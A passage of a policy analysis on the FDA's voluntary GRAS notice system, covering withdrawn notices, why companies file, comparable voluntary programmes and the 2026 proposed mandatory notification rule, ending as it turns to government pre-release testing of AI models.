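| 2016–March 2025 | 108 | 0 |

In the 22 years from 2003, companies withdrew 187 notices for human food and the FDA sent one insufficient-basis letter. (Its letter about the fungal oil in GRN 1186 evidently came after that period.) In practice, when a notice fails, the company almost always withdraws it.

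The FDA gives two explanations for the shift. It stopped filing submissions that lacked much of the required information, some of which would previously have received an insufficient-basis letter. It also became more willing to raise its questions with companies, which could then withdraw and submit again. Both explanations are plausible, and the first means that these counts exclude the worst submissions.

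The FDA can refuse a company's request to stop evaluating a notice and send an insufficient-basis letter instead. It once did this to a company that had withdrawn a notice, refiled it and then tried to withdraw it again. The agency also said in 2016 that it would probably send such a letter if it saw a safety concern that no amendment, new notice or other submission could resolve. Few concerns would qualify, since another study could in principle fill almost any gap in the evidence. According to these figures, the agency sent no letters of either kind for human food between the rule and March 2025.

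### What reviewers had objected to

The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) has examined a substantial number of withdrawn notices to find out why companies withdrew them. In a letter to the FDA's deputy commissioner for food, EDF (2025) described the FDA reviewers' concerns in four cases and what EDF knew about whether each product was on sale.

Venetron is a plant extract promoted for stress relief, and its maker was marketing it as self-certified GRAS. FDA reviewers had complained that the notice did not describe the extract's contents in detail or discuss which foods it would be added to. The notice also did not address the known risks of the extract's components, including reproductive effects from one compound and cancer in rats from another. The reviewers also said Venetron could not meet the GRAS standard because the company's health claims made it a new drug.

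GABA, a compound that carries signals in the brain, was on sale as PharmaGABA, which its maker described as an ingredient in many kinds of food worldwide. The reviewers had calculated that people could consume more GABA than the toxicology data supported as safe. They found no studies of its effects on reproduction or development, and too little evidence to rule out effects on people with high blood pressure.

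The third case was EGCG, a green tea compound sold in the United States as Teavigo and, more commonly, as green tea extract. Its notice did not address published laboratory work on human cells suggesting that such compounds might cause leukaemia in fetuses. It also did not explain animal studies that found effects on the thyroid, liver and other organs, or possible interactions with common painkillers. The European Commission put green tea extracts containing EGCG on its list of restricted substances in 2022.

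COZ corn oil comes from the mash left over when distillers make ethanol, and that mash can contain antibiotics. The reviewers wanted better information on antibiotics, pesticides and mould toxins in the oil, among many other things. EDF could not tell whether anyone was marketing the oil for human food.

Three of the four products were on sale after reviewers had raised serious questions. EDF picked these examples, so they cannot show how common this is among withdrawn ingredients. Its letter also does not compare the doses and foods on the market with those in the notices. A lower dose of GABA would answer the objection about intake, but not the one about missing reproductive studies. Most of the objections concern things a company had failed to explain or test. They are reasons to doubt that the use was GRAS, but much weaker evidence that the products have hurt anyone.

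A withdrawal may also have little effect on buyers. The maker of a spermidine product withdrew its notice, GRN 889, yet a health website said the FDA had given the product GRAS status. EDF found no GRAS claim on the manufacturer's web page, so the error may have been the health website's alone.

CIRS Group, a consultancy that helps companies prepare notices, gives a less selective picture in *Ceased FDA GRAS Reviews*, which classifies the reasons for 29 withdrawals between 2022 and 2025. Safety concerns featured in 86% of them, a lack of supporting data in 52%, problems with estimated intake in 34% and effects on vulnerable groups in 24%. The 86% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because CIRS counted missing or misread toxicology studies as safety concerns. One producer of algal oil used cobalt salts in manufacturing but had not tested the finished oil for cobalt. In another case, the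 only problem CIRS mentions is that a company had put two microbes into one notice, and the FDA wanted a notice for each.

### Do companies come back with better evidence?

The withdrawals may have an innocent explanation. A company learns from the reviewers what its case lacks, withdraws its notice, does the missing work and files again. If most withdrawals happened this way, they would suggest that voluntary review was improving the evidence behind new ingredients, and the low number of insufficient-basis letters would hardly matter.

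A company that withdraws its notice can file again. Impossible Foods withdrew its first notice in 2015 and got a no-questions letter on its second in 2018. The FDA said in 2016 that companies had refiled successfully after a withdrawal "in many cases", and that many of its questions had not concerned a fundamental safety problem. Some companies had withdrawn to revise an intake estimate or to prepare a version without confidential information.

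Other withdrawals are harder to classify. In July 2016 NutraMax withdrew a notice for a monk fruit sweetener to change its "product profiles and specifications", according to the FDA's *Agency Response Letter GRAS Notice No. GRN 000629*. The withdrawal may have had nothing to do with safety, but the FDA's practice at the time was to repeat whatever reason the company gave, so the letter would have read the same if reviewers had first raised doubts about safety.

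The FDA has not put a number on "many cases." The best available count is very old. *GRAS Notification Procedure* reports that when the agency had received only 118 notices, companies had withdrawn 16 and refiled six of those. They had also refiled three of the 15 notices that drew insufficient-basis letters. If companies had refiled the same 38% of all 231 withdrawn notices, about 87 would have been refiled and 144 would not. This estimate is rough because 16 cases are few and some of those companies may have refiled after the count. It also includes every refiled notice, and some of those fail the second time.

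Phynova, for example, withdrew two notices for white mulberry leaf extract, both on the FDA's recommendation. It filed the first in January 2020. Reviewers found that the company used an amino acid, L-leucine, in manufacturing without approval or a GRAS conclusion for that use. Phynova offered to send an amendment removing the L-leucine, but FDA's *GRAS Notice No. GRN 000894* (2020) records that the agency recommended withdrawing the notice and refiling with a revised process. Phynova refiled, but the second notice had more serious problems. The agency explained in FDA's *GRAS Notice No. GRN 000992* (2022) that the company had not adequately addressed the extract's safety for people with diabetes or kidney impairment, given the known activity of its main component, or the effects of eating it over the long term. Neither of the FDA's letters addresses whether the extract was on sale.

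Someone reading only the first letter would have thought Phynova had a manufacturing problem to fix. The public learned of the safety gaps from the second letter, and only because Phynova chose to refile.

It would not be hard to count how many withdrawn notices were later resubmitted. A January 2009 copy of the FDA's inventory marks a withdrawn notice for bovine globulin as resubmitted under a new number, and CIRS Group identified two resubmissions in its review of early 2025. The FDA's economists calculated that notices which failed at first and later drew no questions took an average of 723 days from the first filing to the final letter. They must have matched the old and new notices to get that average, but they did not report how many there were.

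That average is a reason to be cautious about innocent explanations for withdrawals. Notices in general took about 195 days from filing to closure, according to figures that mostly predate 2017. A company that withdraws its notice and eventually succeeds therefore spends nearly two years without the FDA's agreement, and it can sell its product the whole time. Impossible Foods began selling its burger in restaurants during such a gap.

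### What outsiders can find out

The mulberry letters are fairly typical of the fuller letters the FDA promised from October 2016, with a short paragraph on what was missing and who suggested stopping the review. If a company's explanation leaves out what happened, the agency is supposed to add its own account. The letters can be slow to appear, however. Phynova asked to withdraw its second notice on 15 November 2021, and the FDA did not sign the letter explaining the withdrawal until 6 May 2022.

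According to EDF, the detailed correspondence behind a letter, including the reviewers' concerns about a company's safety case, is available only to people who request it under the Freedom of Information Act. For withdrawals before October 2016, such a request may be the only way to learn why the company withdrew its notice. The telephone note that NRDC quoted is part of this unpublished record, as is much of what is known about Venetron.

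An outsider cannot reliably learn from the letters or the correspondence whether people are eating the ingredient. Companies do not have to report sales to the FDA after withdrawing a notice, so EDF looked for the products in companies' marketing. EDF has asked the agency to investigate each of the withdrawn notices, which numbered 192 for human food in April 2024. The FDA already knows the companies, the substances and its reviewers' objections, so it would mainly need to ask each company what it is selling now and on what evidence.

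## Why do companies submit to review they could avoid?

By March 2025, 673 notifiers had filed 1,309 GRAS notices, none of them required by law. A company that files shows its evidence to competitors and risks an unfavourable public letter from the FDA, and filing does not change its right to sell. Yet filing has become more common. Companies filed about 25 notices a year for human food from 1998 to 2008, based on figures in GAO's *Food Safety* (2010). The FDA's later totals average about 49 a year from 2009 to 2015 and 67 a year since then.

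When FDA (2016) estimated the costs and benefits of its final rule, it assumed that companies would file only if they expected to be no worse off by filing. That is probably right, but the agency did not quantify the benefit.

### What an FDA letter is worth to a company

The best-documented reason for filing is that customers ask for the FDA's no-questions letter. FDA officials and industry representatives told GAO that the letter helps an ingredient maker sell to food manufacturers, which may require or prefer FDA-reviewed ingredients. CIRS Group reports that the letters are more widely recognized than self-certification. Neither source shows how many buyers insist on a letter. GAO relied on interviews, and CIRS earns money by preparing notices.

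Companies have also refiled notices that failed the first time. By October 2009, according to the GAO, they had refiled 16 of the 41 notices they had withdrawn and 6 of the 16 that had drawn insufficient-basis letters. All of those companies could have relied on their own conclusions instead, so they presumably wanted the FDA's no-questions letter.

GAO also spoke to an international food marketer that reaches about five GRAS conclusions a year without telling the FDA. It may use the ingredients in its own products and so have no customer to persuade. Or it may see little risk, since most of its conclusions concern new uses of substances that are already GRAS for other uses.

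Some companies value the review as a second opinion. One representative told GAO that scrutiny by FDA scientists gave the company extra assurance of safety. A company can get some of this assurance before it files, because the FDA will informally review its evidence at a meeting. If the FDA expects the evidence to fall short, the company can drop the notice before it reaches the public inventory.

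There is much less evidence that companies file to protect themselves in lawsuits. A letter might help a defendant argue that it had taken reasonable care, but it offers little protection because it is not an approval. The people who explained companies' motives to GAO talked about sales and reassurance. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, raised legal liability in its comments on a 2001 FDA proposal about engineered crops, but as a reason for companies to sell safe products. A company can respond to that pressure by testing its product carefully without contacting the FDA.

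Access to foreign markets is also a weak explanation. Foreign companies submitted 617 of the 1,309 notices (47%), according to the FDA, and 503 of those came from countries where English is not the main language. These companies were trying to sell in the United States. The FDA told GAO that it knew of no other country with a law like the GRAS exemption, so its letter cannot replace another country's authorisation. A more likely reason is that American buyers know less about distant suppliers, so they want more proof from them. Testing this would require knowing how many self-certifying companies are foreign, and the FDA has no data on that.

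Companies may also fear enforcement. If a self-certified use turns out not to be GRAS, the FDA can send the company a warning letter and publish it. Speakers at a food-law conference argued that duties under the Food Safety Modernization Act, a 2011 law, should persuade companies to stop self-certifying, according to The Tan Sheet's *Transparency Sought From FDA In GRAS Notification Filing Decisions*. Filings increased in the years after the law passed, but they might have increased anyway if more buyers were asking for FDA response letters. The FDA has hardly ever asked to see a file that a company had not submitted, so companies that did not submit one had little reason to expect a request.

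### Engineered plants: a voluntary system that almost everyone used

The FDA has a second voluntary programme, for foods from genetically engineered plants, and nearly all developers seem to have taken part. The agency's 1992 policy said that developers were responsible for the safety of these foods and that it expected them to consult it before selling. It presumed that the transferred genetic material was GRAS, but a new protein or oil in the plant might not be, and would then need approval as a food additive. If a developer wrongly treated such a substance as GRAS, its whole crop could be unlawful to sell as food, so it had good reason to settle the question early.

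In the consultations FDA (2001) describes, the developer meets the agency, sometimes years before marketing, to identify questions about safety, nutrition and legal status. Once the developer thinks it has enough data to answer them, it submits a summary of its own assessment, which FDA scientists evaluate. In an early case, the biotechnology company Calgene consulted the agency about its Flavr Savr tomato, which contained an enzyme that makes cells resistant to two antibiotics used in medicine. That voluntary consultation led to a food additive petition and, in 1994, a binding FDA decision to approve it.

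By January 2001 the FDA had completed more than 45 consultations, and it believed that every developer with an engineered food on the US market had consulted it first. HHS, its parent department, stated this as fact in a press release. FMI (2001), a comment from food retailers, repeated it, citing the FDA. The claim therefore had only one source, but it is more believable than a similar claim about food ingredients would be. The Department of Agriculture kept a list of field tests of engineered plants, so outsiders could see which plants were being developed. The market was also small. The consultations covered 11 crops and nine general types of modification, such as resistance to insects or herbicides.

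Grain buyers probably had a lot to do with developers' habit of consulting the FDA. Grain handlers mix the harvests of many farms, so one variety that a customer or country rejects can cause trouble for a whole shipment. FeedNavigator's *Feed industry* (2016) reports that grain, milling, oilseed and export associations jointly pressed the FDA to consider international trade in its biotechnology policy. When US agencies later published documents on genome-edited plants, the National Grain and Feed Association (NGFA) called for consistent policies worldwide to avoid costly trade disruptions, according to World Grain's *NGFA, NCGA want trade considered in new biotech policies*. Both statements were addressed to governments and came long after the habit had formed. They show that buyers had a strong interest in orderly review, but not that buyers made it a condition of purchase in the 1990s.

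Public suspicion gave developers another reason. The FDA received more than 35,000 written comments after three public meetings on engineered foods in 1999. A company selling such a contested product would want to tell customers that the agency had looked at it.

### Why the FDA wanted to make consultation compulsory

In January 2001 the FDA proposed that developers should have to notify it at least 120 days before selling an engineered food. The agency thought the existing process had worked and that companies were taking part, but it doubted that full participation would last as the technology spread. Earlier traits had mostly helped the farmer, but developers were starting to change the food itself. The FDA also expected more engineered crops to come from abroad, and it expected to know less about those. Members of the public had also asked whether companies would keep informing the agency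 if they didn't have to.

The FDA gave an example of what could go wrong. A company had put a Brazil nut gene into soybeans to make better animal feed. Its own tests showed that people allergic to Brazil nuts also reacted to the soybeans, and the company never sold them. It handled this well without being forced to, but the FDA did not want to depend on every future developer running the same test.

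The Biotechnology Industry Organization (2001), the industry's trade body, welcomed the proposed duty to notify the FDA as a milestone in maintaining consumer confidence. Its members already consulted the agency, so the duty would have added little work for them, and it would have bound any competitor that might otherwise have skipped consultation. CEI objected that the FDA was abandoning its policy of judging new plants by their characteristics rather than by how they were made.

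According to ASTA (2026), a guide from the American Seed Trade Association, consultation is still voluntary, and the FDA is not expected to review a submission exhaustively. Grainnet's *FDA Issues Guidance for Gene-Edited Crops* explains that the agency now considers a voluntary meeting sufficient for genome-edited crops that raise no food safety questions.

High participation is therefore weak evidence that the review is thorough. The developer chooses what goes into its summary, and if FDA scientists ask for more, they cannot compel an answer under a voluntary procedure. GAO found that companies submitting GRAS notices did not always answer the agency's questions promptly, and the FDA set no deadline for them. If a company never replied, the agency might eventually suggest that it withdraw its notice.

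### Food contact notifications: a right that competitors do not share

Substances in food packaging and processing equipment can pass into food in small amounts. A company generally has to notify the FDA before selling a new substance of this kind, unless the use is exempt, for instance because it is GRAS. The clearance covers only the company that files, so a competitor that makes the same substance has to submit its own notification.

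A GRAS letter offers no such protection. The evidence has to be public, and if a use is GRAS for one company, it is GRAS for any other that makes the same substance to the same specifications. Competitors can therefore rely for free on studies the first company paid for.

A company whose packaging substance might qualify as GRAS can choose between a GRAS notice and a food contact notification. The FDA reports that GRAS notices for these substances are rare because companies generally prefer food contact notifications, which give them market exclusivity. If so, companies accept a procedure they could have avoided in exchange for a legal advantage only the FDA can give. Keller & Heckman's *FDA Announces Proposed Mandatory GRAS Notification Rule* (2026) notes that the August 2026 proposal would preserve this choice in certain circumstances.

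The FDA gives no figures for this preference, and GRAS notices for packaging substances may also be missing because some companies self-certify them and file nothing. The 2011 estimate of 1,000 self-certified substances included some that touch food. The agency has asked the public how many companies do this, so it evidently doesn't know. Exclusivity attracts some companies that would otherwise file a GRAS notice, but it may attract few of those that would rather not deal with the FDA at all.

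### Animal feed: when another regulator wants to see the letter

States also regulate animal feed, and some do not accept self-certification, although federal law does. NGFA (2024) warns its members that state officials may reject an ingredient that has not been through a process involving FDA review. The Association of American Feed Control Officials (AAFCO), whose members include state regulators, lists the substances that have received no-questions letters, and most state officials accept those, according to Petfood Industry's *Independent conclusions of GRAS*.

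California has gone further and proposed to write the FDA's letter into its rules. The California Department of Food and Agriculture's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) explains that, under the state's feed law, "approved by" the FDA would cover any ingredient that is listed in federal regulations or has received an FDA letter indicating that it is GRAS. That would give the letter a legal effect it lacks in federal law.

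States also relied on a list of accepted feed ingredients that AAFCO has published since 1920. Under an agreement dating from 2007, FDA scientists reviewed each proposed addition before AAFCO's members voted on it. The FDA let that agreement expire on 1 October 2024. California adopted the 2024 list through emergency regulations within six weeks. The FDA created a new voluntary consultation, described in its *CVM GFI #294 Animal Food Ingredient Consultation (AFIC)*. State regulators and the industry built their own review route, according to Venable (2026). Companies still needed a review that the states would accept, so they helped to replace the one they had lost.

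These other routes make the filing figures hard to interpret. Only 36 notifiers had filed GRAS notices for animal feed by March 2025, but many companies could satisfy the states through AAFCO's list instead. The high withdrawal rate for feed notices is better, though ambiguous, evidence that state regulators push weaker cases towards the FDA.

### When voluntary review has had force

These cases suggest that four things made voluntary review matter: a reward only the reviewer can give, buyers or other regulators who reject unreviewed products, a public result, and a credible penalty. They did not all work the same way, and not all four were needed at once.

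The effect of a reward is clearest among makers of food contact substances, who can choose between a route that offers exclusivity and one that offers only a GRAS letter from the FDA. They rarely file for the letter. But hundreds of makers of other ingredients do, although it gives them no exclusive right, so a legal reward is not essential as long as customers value the letter.

Whether a company submits to review therefore depends on whether its customers ask for it, and some products have no customer who asks. Energy drink makers, for example, added caffeine to products they marketed to the public for their stimulant effect. FDA (2016) complained that when companies introduce such uses without consulting it, the agency can only react afterwards and has difficulty estimating how much people consume. Business customers don't always insist on a GRAS notice either, and tara flour passed through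 three American companies without one.

A public result seems to matter less for getting companies to take part. Before 1970, manufacturers frequently asked the FDA for opinion letters that often nobody else saw, and developers of engineered plants consulted the agency even though it disclosed each consultation only at the end. Some companies may have come forward because the process was private. But someone buying from a competitor could not use an opinion letter they hadn't seen, and the public could not tell which plant consultations were under way. The FDA's 2001 proposal would have changed this by having the agency announce each notice when the review began, as it explained in a letter that March (FDA (2001)).

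GRAS notices are more open, but they don't make everything public. A buyer who looks up Venetron, the stress-relief extract, can find that its maker withdrew the notice. The detailed exchanges with reviewers are available only through a records request, according to EDF, and the maker kept marketing the extract as self-certified. Customers had little reason to refuse the product because they could see that the review had stopped, but not everything the reviewers had found.

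The effect of a penalty is easiest to see with caffeine. When the FDA warned four makers of caffeinated alcoholic drinks in 2010, the federal alcohol regulator told them that it would consider the drinks mislabelled if the FDA judged them adulterated, which would make it a violation to sell or ship them across state lines. The companies stopped distributing them. In the FDA's account, energy drink makers faced no comparable second threat, and the agency turned to discussions with trade associations and the National Academies of Science. The comparison is imperfect, because the FDA could cite published expert concerns about mixing caffeine with alcohol, while the industry was still reviewing the evidence on caffeine more generally. The threat also worked only after the alcoholic drinks were on sale.

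## Would compulsory GRAS notices close the gaps?

The makers of caffeinated alcoholic drinks did not have to explain to the FDA why they thought their use of caffeine was safe until the agency asked. On 11 August 2026, the FDA proposed a rule that would require companies to send it such an explanation for most new uses they consider GRAS. As of 5 December 2026, notification is still voluntary, and the proposal is open for public comment until 9 December.

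### From the health secretary's direction to a proposed rule

On 10 March 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, directed the FDA to explore a rule that would stop companies from selling GRAS ingredients without telling the agency. Latham & Watkins' *HHS Directs FDA to Explore Rulemaking to Increase Oversight of Food Ingredients* inferred from the announcement that companies would have to notify the FDA before they started selling. The government then scheduled a proposal for October 2025 in its regulatory agenda, according to National Law Review's *A Step Closer to the Proposed End of the Self-Affirmed GRAS Pathway* (2025). The proposal came ten months late, and it would let companies start selling before notifying the FDA.

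*Food Additives and GRAS Substances* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) summarises the FDA's three reasons for changing course. Some companies' safety analyses had been too weak to keep unapproved additives out of food. Companies could withdraw a notice after reviewers raised concerns, then sell the ingredient without addressing them. And the agency could not police additives it did not know about. Critics had been making these points for years, and the FDA had heard them before it chose to keep notification voluntary in 2016.

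### Who would have to notify

The duty would fall on anyone who introduces a substance into interstate commerce as GRAS, for people or for animals. Gibson Dunn lists seven exceptions for human food:

1. An existing no-questions letter covers the use, even if the FDA sent it to another company. The letter does not count if the identity, manufacture or use of the substance differs significantly.
2. FDA regulations already list or affirm the use as GRAS.
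3. The ingredient has a natural biological origin, and Americans widely ate it for its nutrients before 1958 without known harm. The same exception covers small departures from some uses that the FDA has affirmed as GRAS.
4. The FDA has considered the use in another established process, such as its consultations on engineered plants, and its public documents do not call for a notice.
5. The FDA has exempted the use because people would consume so little of the substance.
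6. A food contact notification covers the use, for the company named in it.
7. The company has sent a short "streamlined submission" for a use already on the market, and the FDA has not demanded more.

The third exception is narrower than the GRAS exemption itself. Hahn, Fawell and Hannah (2026) point out in *FDA proposes mandatory GRAS notification requirement* that a synthetic ingredient that Americans commonly ate before 1958 would need a notice, and so would one that people ate mainly abroad. The proposal also does not expressly exempt flavourings that the industry's own panel has judged to be GRAS.

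Consumer Reports objects to the fourth exception because the consultations on engineered plants are voluntary and the FDA does not independently verify safety in them. *A Regulatory Mirage* (Ronholm and Hansen, 2026), the group's analysis of the proposal, calls for premarket safety assessments of foods from these plants instead. But the exception would give developers a new reason to keep consulting, because a developer that skipped the consultation might have to file a GRAS notice for whatever it had added to the plant.

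### The short form for ingredients already on sale

The streamlined submission would contain the company's name and address, the name of the substance, its intended uses and levels, and evidence that it was on the market before the rule took effect. A company that had withdrawn a notice would add the file number. Companies would not have to send safety data or explain why the use is GRAS. The FDA would put the information on a public list without reviewing it, and could later ask questions or demand a full notice or a food additive petition. Hahn and colleagues note that the proposal sets no criteria for making that demand.

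If the FDA published a final rule on 1 July 2027, for example, the rule would take effect 60 days later, on 30 August. Only uses on the market before that date would qualify for the short form, and companies would have until 30 August 2028 to send it. Companies that owed a full notice would have to comply by the end of February 2029, eighteen months after the rule took effect.

Ronholm and Hansen warn that companies will rush new ingredients onto the market to qualify for the short form. They say the rush will last until a year after the rule takes effect, which seems to confuse the deadline for the form with the earlier deadline for having the ingredient on sale. But companies already have this incentive. Arnall Golden Gregory's *Self-GRAS No More?* (2026) advises them to preserve records of when their existing uses entered interstate commerce.

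They also object that the form would identify secret ingredients but not disclose the safety case for them. That is true, and the FDA would still have to find out for itself which ones were unsafe. But a list of names and uses would be useful because auditors could draw a random sample of self-certified ingredients from it, which they can't do now, and the agency could ask for the files behind the sample.

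### What would happen to a company's notice

A company would meet the notification requirement only once the FDA had filed its notice. The agency would decide within 45 days whether to file it, and Arnold & Porter's *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification Requirement* (2026) notes that this decision would depend only on whether the notice was complete. The FDA could then extend its evaluation twice instead of once, raising the maximum review time from 270 days to 360.

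If a company withdrew its notice, it would no longer have met the duty to notify. Oddly, it would still be in compliance after an insufficient-basis letter, because it would have given the FDA the information the rule requires. The agency would take the letter into account when deciding whether the ingredient was an unapproved additive.

Today, a company whose notice is going badly almost always withdraws it. If notices were compulsory, the company would have to either break the rule by withdrawing or wait for a public finding against its ingredient. Many companies would probably still withdraw, because the only stated consequence of breaking the rule is a higher priority for post-market review, while an insufficient-basis letter could bring the same attention and also drive away customers.

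For ingredients already on sale, the short form would weaken the provision further. A company that withdrew a notice years ago could satisfy the rule by writing the old file number on the form, without answering the reviewers' objections. But the FDA would then know which ingredients with withdrawn notices were on the market. EDF had to search companies' marketing to find that out.

The proposal also states explicitly that the FDA may question a company after sending a no-questions letter, and may update or rescind the letter. This would apply to letters the FDA has already sent. One letter can exempt every company whose use it covers from the duty to notify, so rescinding it would presumably restore that duty for all of them.

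Consumer Reports considers the proposal's treatment of confidential data a step backwards, since a company could withhold unpublished safety information from the public. This objection is weaker than the others because companies can already claim confidentiality, and the proposal would require a company that did so for safety data to explain how experts could generally recognise the use as safe without seeing the data. A company that failed to mark material as confidential would lose the claim.

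### Selling first, and the penalty for silence

The FDA stresses that it is not proposing premarket review. A company could start selling a new ingredient before sending a notice and keep selling it while the agency reviewed the notice. Ronholm and Hansen ask whether a company could sell for six months before notifying, and they find no clear timeline in the proposal to prevent that.

A company that never notified the FDA would not automatically be selling an unlawful ingredient. Hahn and colleagues observe that the proposal does not make it a prohibited act to sell an ingredient without the notice. The FDA would treat the missing notice as a factor in deciding which substances to review after they reach the market. If it concluded that the use was not GRAS, it could seize the food or send a warning letter, as it can now.

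How much this penalty matters depends partly on how many substances the FDA reviews. HHS's *Fact Sheet* describes the FDA's first systematic process for assessing substances already on the market. But the FDA can't prioritize a substance it doesn't know exists, and the companies with the weakest cases have the most reason not to file notices. Ronholm and Hansen conclude that disclosure would remain essentially voluntary.

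That conclusion underrates the pressure that the companies' customers could apply. At present a food manufacturer learns little from an ingredient's absence from the FDA's inventory, because suppliers are free not to notify the agency. Under the rule, an ingredient would be missing from the public lists only if it fell under an exception or its supplier had ignored a federal requirement, and the manufacturer could ask which. Companies that sell directly to the public, such as energy drink makers, would still face little of this pressure.

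### The cost, and whether the FDA has the staff

At a 3% discount rate, FDA economists estimate that the rule would cost $10.5 million a year over ten years (range $4.1 million to $24.6 million), or $89.6 million in total present value (range $34.9 million to $210 million). At a 7% rate, the annual estimate is $11.7 million. The economists estimate that each affected small business would pay between $7,800 and $53,100, and that the burden on small businesses would exceed 3% of annual revenue.

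Most of the costs in the FDA's estimate are for paperwork, including the roughly three hours an employee would need to read a 45,000-word rule. The estimate omits the cost of extra enforcement and of new safety studies, on which the agency has no information. One passage also gives spending of $193 million or more in at least one year, which seems inconsistent with the central ten-year total of $89.6 million and may be a drafting error. Because the FDA could not quantify the benefits, its analysis can't show whether the rule is worth its cost.

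The FDA has not estimated how many reviewers it would need. Gibson Dunn reads the second 90-day extension as a sign that the agency expects reviews to take longer. The FDA dismissed 3,500 employees in 2025, according to the National Law Review, which does not break the figure down by job. Ronholm and Hansen cite press reports that agency staff warned they could not handle the extra work without more people.

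A trade group warned that the FDA could receive thousands of notices a year, NutraIngredients reported. The earlier estimates of unreported ingredients suggest a smaller increase. Companies already file about 67 human-food notices a year. Adding 18 to 130 unreported substances would bring the total to roughly 85 to 200, so the workload might grow by a quarter or might triple. The true number could be higher because the estimates are old and one substance can need several notices for different uses.

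The FDA would probably receive thousands of notices if companies also had to file for everything already on sale. Its central estimate is that companies have self-certified 2,000 substances, not counting 1,740 flavourings. Full notices for those 2,000 would equal about thirty years of filings at 67 a year. The agency considered requiring full notices for existing substances but proposed the short form instead. The short form leaves the largest gap in the proposal, but it is also the main reason the FDA might be able to administer it.

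### Can the FDA require notices at all?

In 2016, when commenters asked the FDA to make notices compulsory, it answered that it "lack[s] express statutory authority" to do so. It reasoned that Congress had created the exemption because many substances do not need FDA review before sale. It did not decide whether the law implicitly gave it that power.

The Center for Food Safety, whose earlier lawsuit had led to the 2016 rule, sued with EDF and other advocacy groups in 2017 to overturn it. They argued that the FDA had unlawfully handed food companies its duty to keep food safe. A federal district court in New York ruled for the FDA on 30 September 2021, in *Center for Food Safety v. Becerra*.

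According to Logan and Chan's case commentary, *Center for Food Safety v. Becerra*, the court reasoned that the FDA had not given away its duty, because the statute never required it to review GRAS conclusions before sale and it could still act against a company afterwards. The court then applied the *Chevron* doctrine, under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of a silent or ambiguous statute.

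The plaintiffs argued that the statute does address notification, because it requires the FDA to consider the cumulative effect of related substances in the diet, which the agency can hardly do without knowing what the substances are. The court found it "dubious" that Congress would have used such language to impose a duty to notify "without saying so". It also held that a voluntary system was reasonable. Congress had exempted GRAS substances from premarket review and then said nothing about compulsory notices for more than sixty years. Companies were also sending more notices, and compulsory ones would have drawn limited resources away from other food-safety work.

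The court called the plaintiffs' worries about conflicts of interest on GRAS panels "valid", but the plaintiffs lost on every claim and did not appeal.

The court held that the FDA did not have to require notices, but it did not decide whether the FDA may require them, which it considered unclear. The Congressional Research Service says the opinion would not bind a future court, because it is an unpublished district court decision. The opinion also rests on *Chevron*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2024 in *Loper Bright*.

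The FDA now relies on sections 409(a), 409(d) and 701(a) of the federal food law. The first two concern food additive regulations, including the agency's power to propose them on its own initiative, and the third lets it make rules for the law's efficient enforcement. The agency argues that it has to identify unapproved additives among the substances companies call GRAS, and can't do so without knowing what companies are selling.

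The plaintiffs lost a similar argument about cumulative effects in 2021, but they had to show that Congress required compulsory notices, whereas the FDA has to show only that Congress permitted them. Opponents can quote the FDA's own 2016 statement, and its claim in *Becerra* that reviewing compulsory notices would deplete resources it needed for higher priorities. Since *Loper Bright*, judges decide for themselves how best to read a statute, and they may give an agency's view less weight if it has changed its position.

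The FDA probably kept the proposal mild largely out of legal caution. Kyle Diamantas, the acting FDA commissioner, said the proposal would close an information gap while "respecting the limitation to our authority". Loren Israelsen, president of the United Natural Products Alliance, a trade group, told NutraIngredients that the FDA was trying to avoid legal challenges but would very likely face them anyway. Consumer Reports cites a legal analysis that the FDA could go further and require premarket review. That would be harder to defend than a duty to notify, because Congress exempted GRAS uses from premarket approval.

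### New York's attempt to get the evidence

New York's legislature tried to obtain the safety evidence that the short form would leave out. Its Food Safety and Chemical Disclosure Act would have required companies to report GRAS ingredients they had not disclosed to the FDA, along with the scientific basis for considering them safe. The state would have published both.

The Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), an advocacy group, used the FDA's announcement to urge Governor Kathy Hochul to sign the state bill. CSPI (2026) called the federal proposal an important step but said it left "a major gap", because the FDA still would not have complete information about the safety of chemicals already in food.

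New York Governor Hochul vetoed the bill on 20 November 2026, although it had passed the Assembly by 106 votes to 32 and the Senate unanimously. She said that overseeing ingredients is more appropriately a federal role, that the bill would cost the state millions of dollars it had not budgeted, and that the federal government was already working towards many of the same objectives (Post-Journal, *Hochul vetoes food additive, ingredient disclosure bill*, 2026). The International Dairy Foods Association thanked her for the veto (Ohlemeier, *IDFA Thanks New York Governor for Vetoing Food Safety and Chemical Disclosure*, 2026).

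Her last reason is only partly right. The federal proposal would reveal the names and uses of existing ingredients, but not the scientific basis for them, and it isn't yet law. Anna Kelles, the bill's Assembly sponsor, said she would reintroduce it, according to *Hochul vetoes food additives bill, and Kelles vows to bring it back* (2026). The proposed federal rule would not expressly stop New York or any other state from running its own notification programme.

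### Which gaps would close

If the FDA adopted the rule as proposed and it survived in court, its effects would be uneven:

| Gap in the voluntary system | What the rule would change | What would stay open |
|---|---|---|
| The FDA does not know which self-certified ingredients are on sale | Companies would have to report names and uses | The FDA would not receive the safety evidence, and silent companies would be hard to find |
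| Companies can introduce new ingredients in secret | They would owe a full notice with their reasoning | They could sell before sending it and during review |
| Companies can withdraw and keep selling | A withdrawn notice would no longer count | Sales could continue, and the short form would cover many old cases |
| An industry panel judges flavourings without FDA review | New flavourings would generally need a notice | Those already on sale could use the short form |
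| Companies choose who judges their ingredients | The FDA would see more of the resulting conclusions | Companies would still do the choosing |
| A no-questions letter can become outdated | The FDA could expressly rescind it | Someone at the agency would have to re-examine the evidence |

Compulsory notices would do the most to reduce secrecy and the least to ensure that review comes before sale. The importer of a new ingredient as poorly studied as tara flour would have to send the FDA a full notice, but people could be eating the ingredient before a reviewer read it.

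Congress could remove the doubt about the FDA's authority and require companies to wait. HHS has urged it to legislate, and members have introduced at least four bills that would change GRAS. Gibson Dunn reported in August that none of the GRAS bills was bipartisan, and that the likely points of dispute included enforcement powers, the role of the states and who would pay for the reviews. Any bill that has not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

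## On what terms do governments test AI models before release?

The FDA's power over GRAS ingredients comes from a statute, though lawyers dispute how far that power reaches. But no US federal law or British law requires a developer to give government testers a frontier model before release. Testers depend on agreements with developers, and the public knows most of the terms of those agreements only from announcements.

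### From promises to agreements

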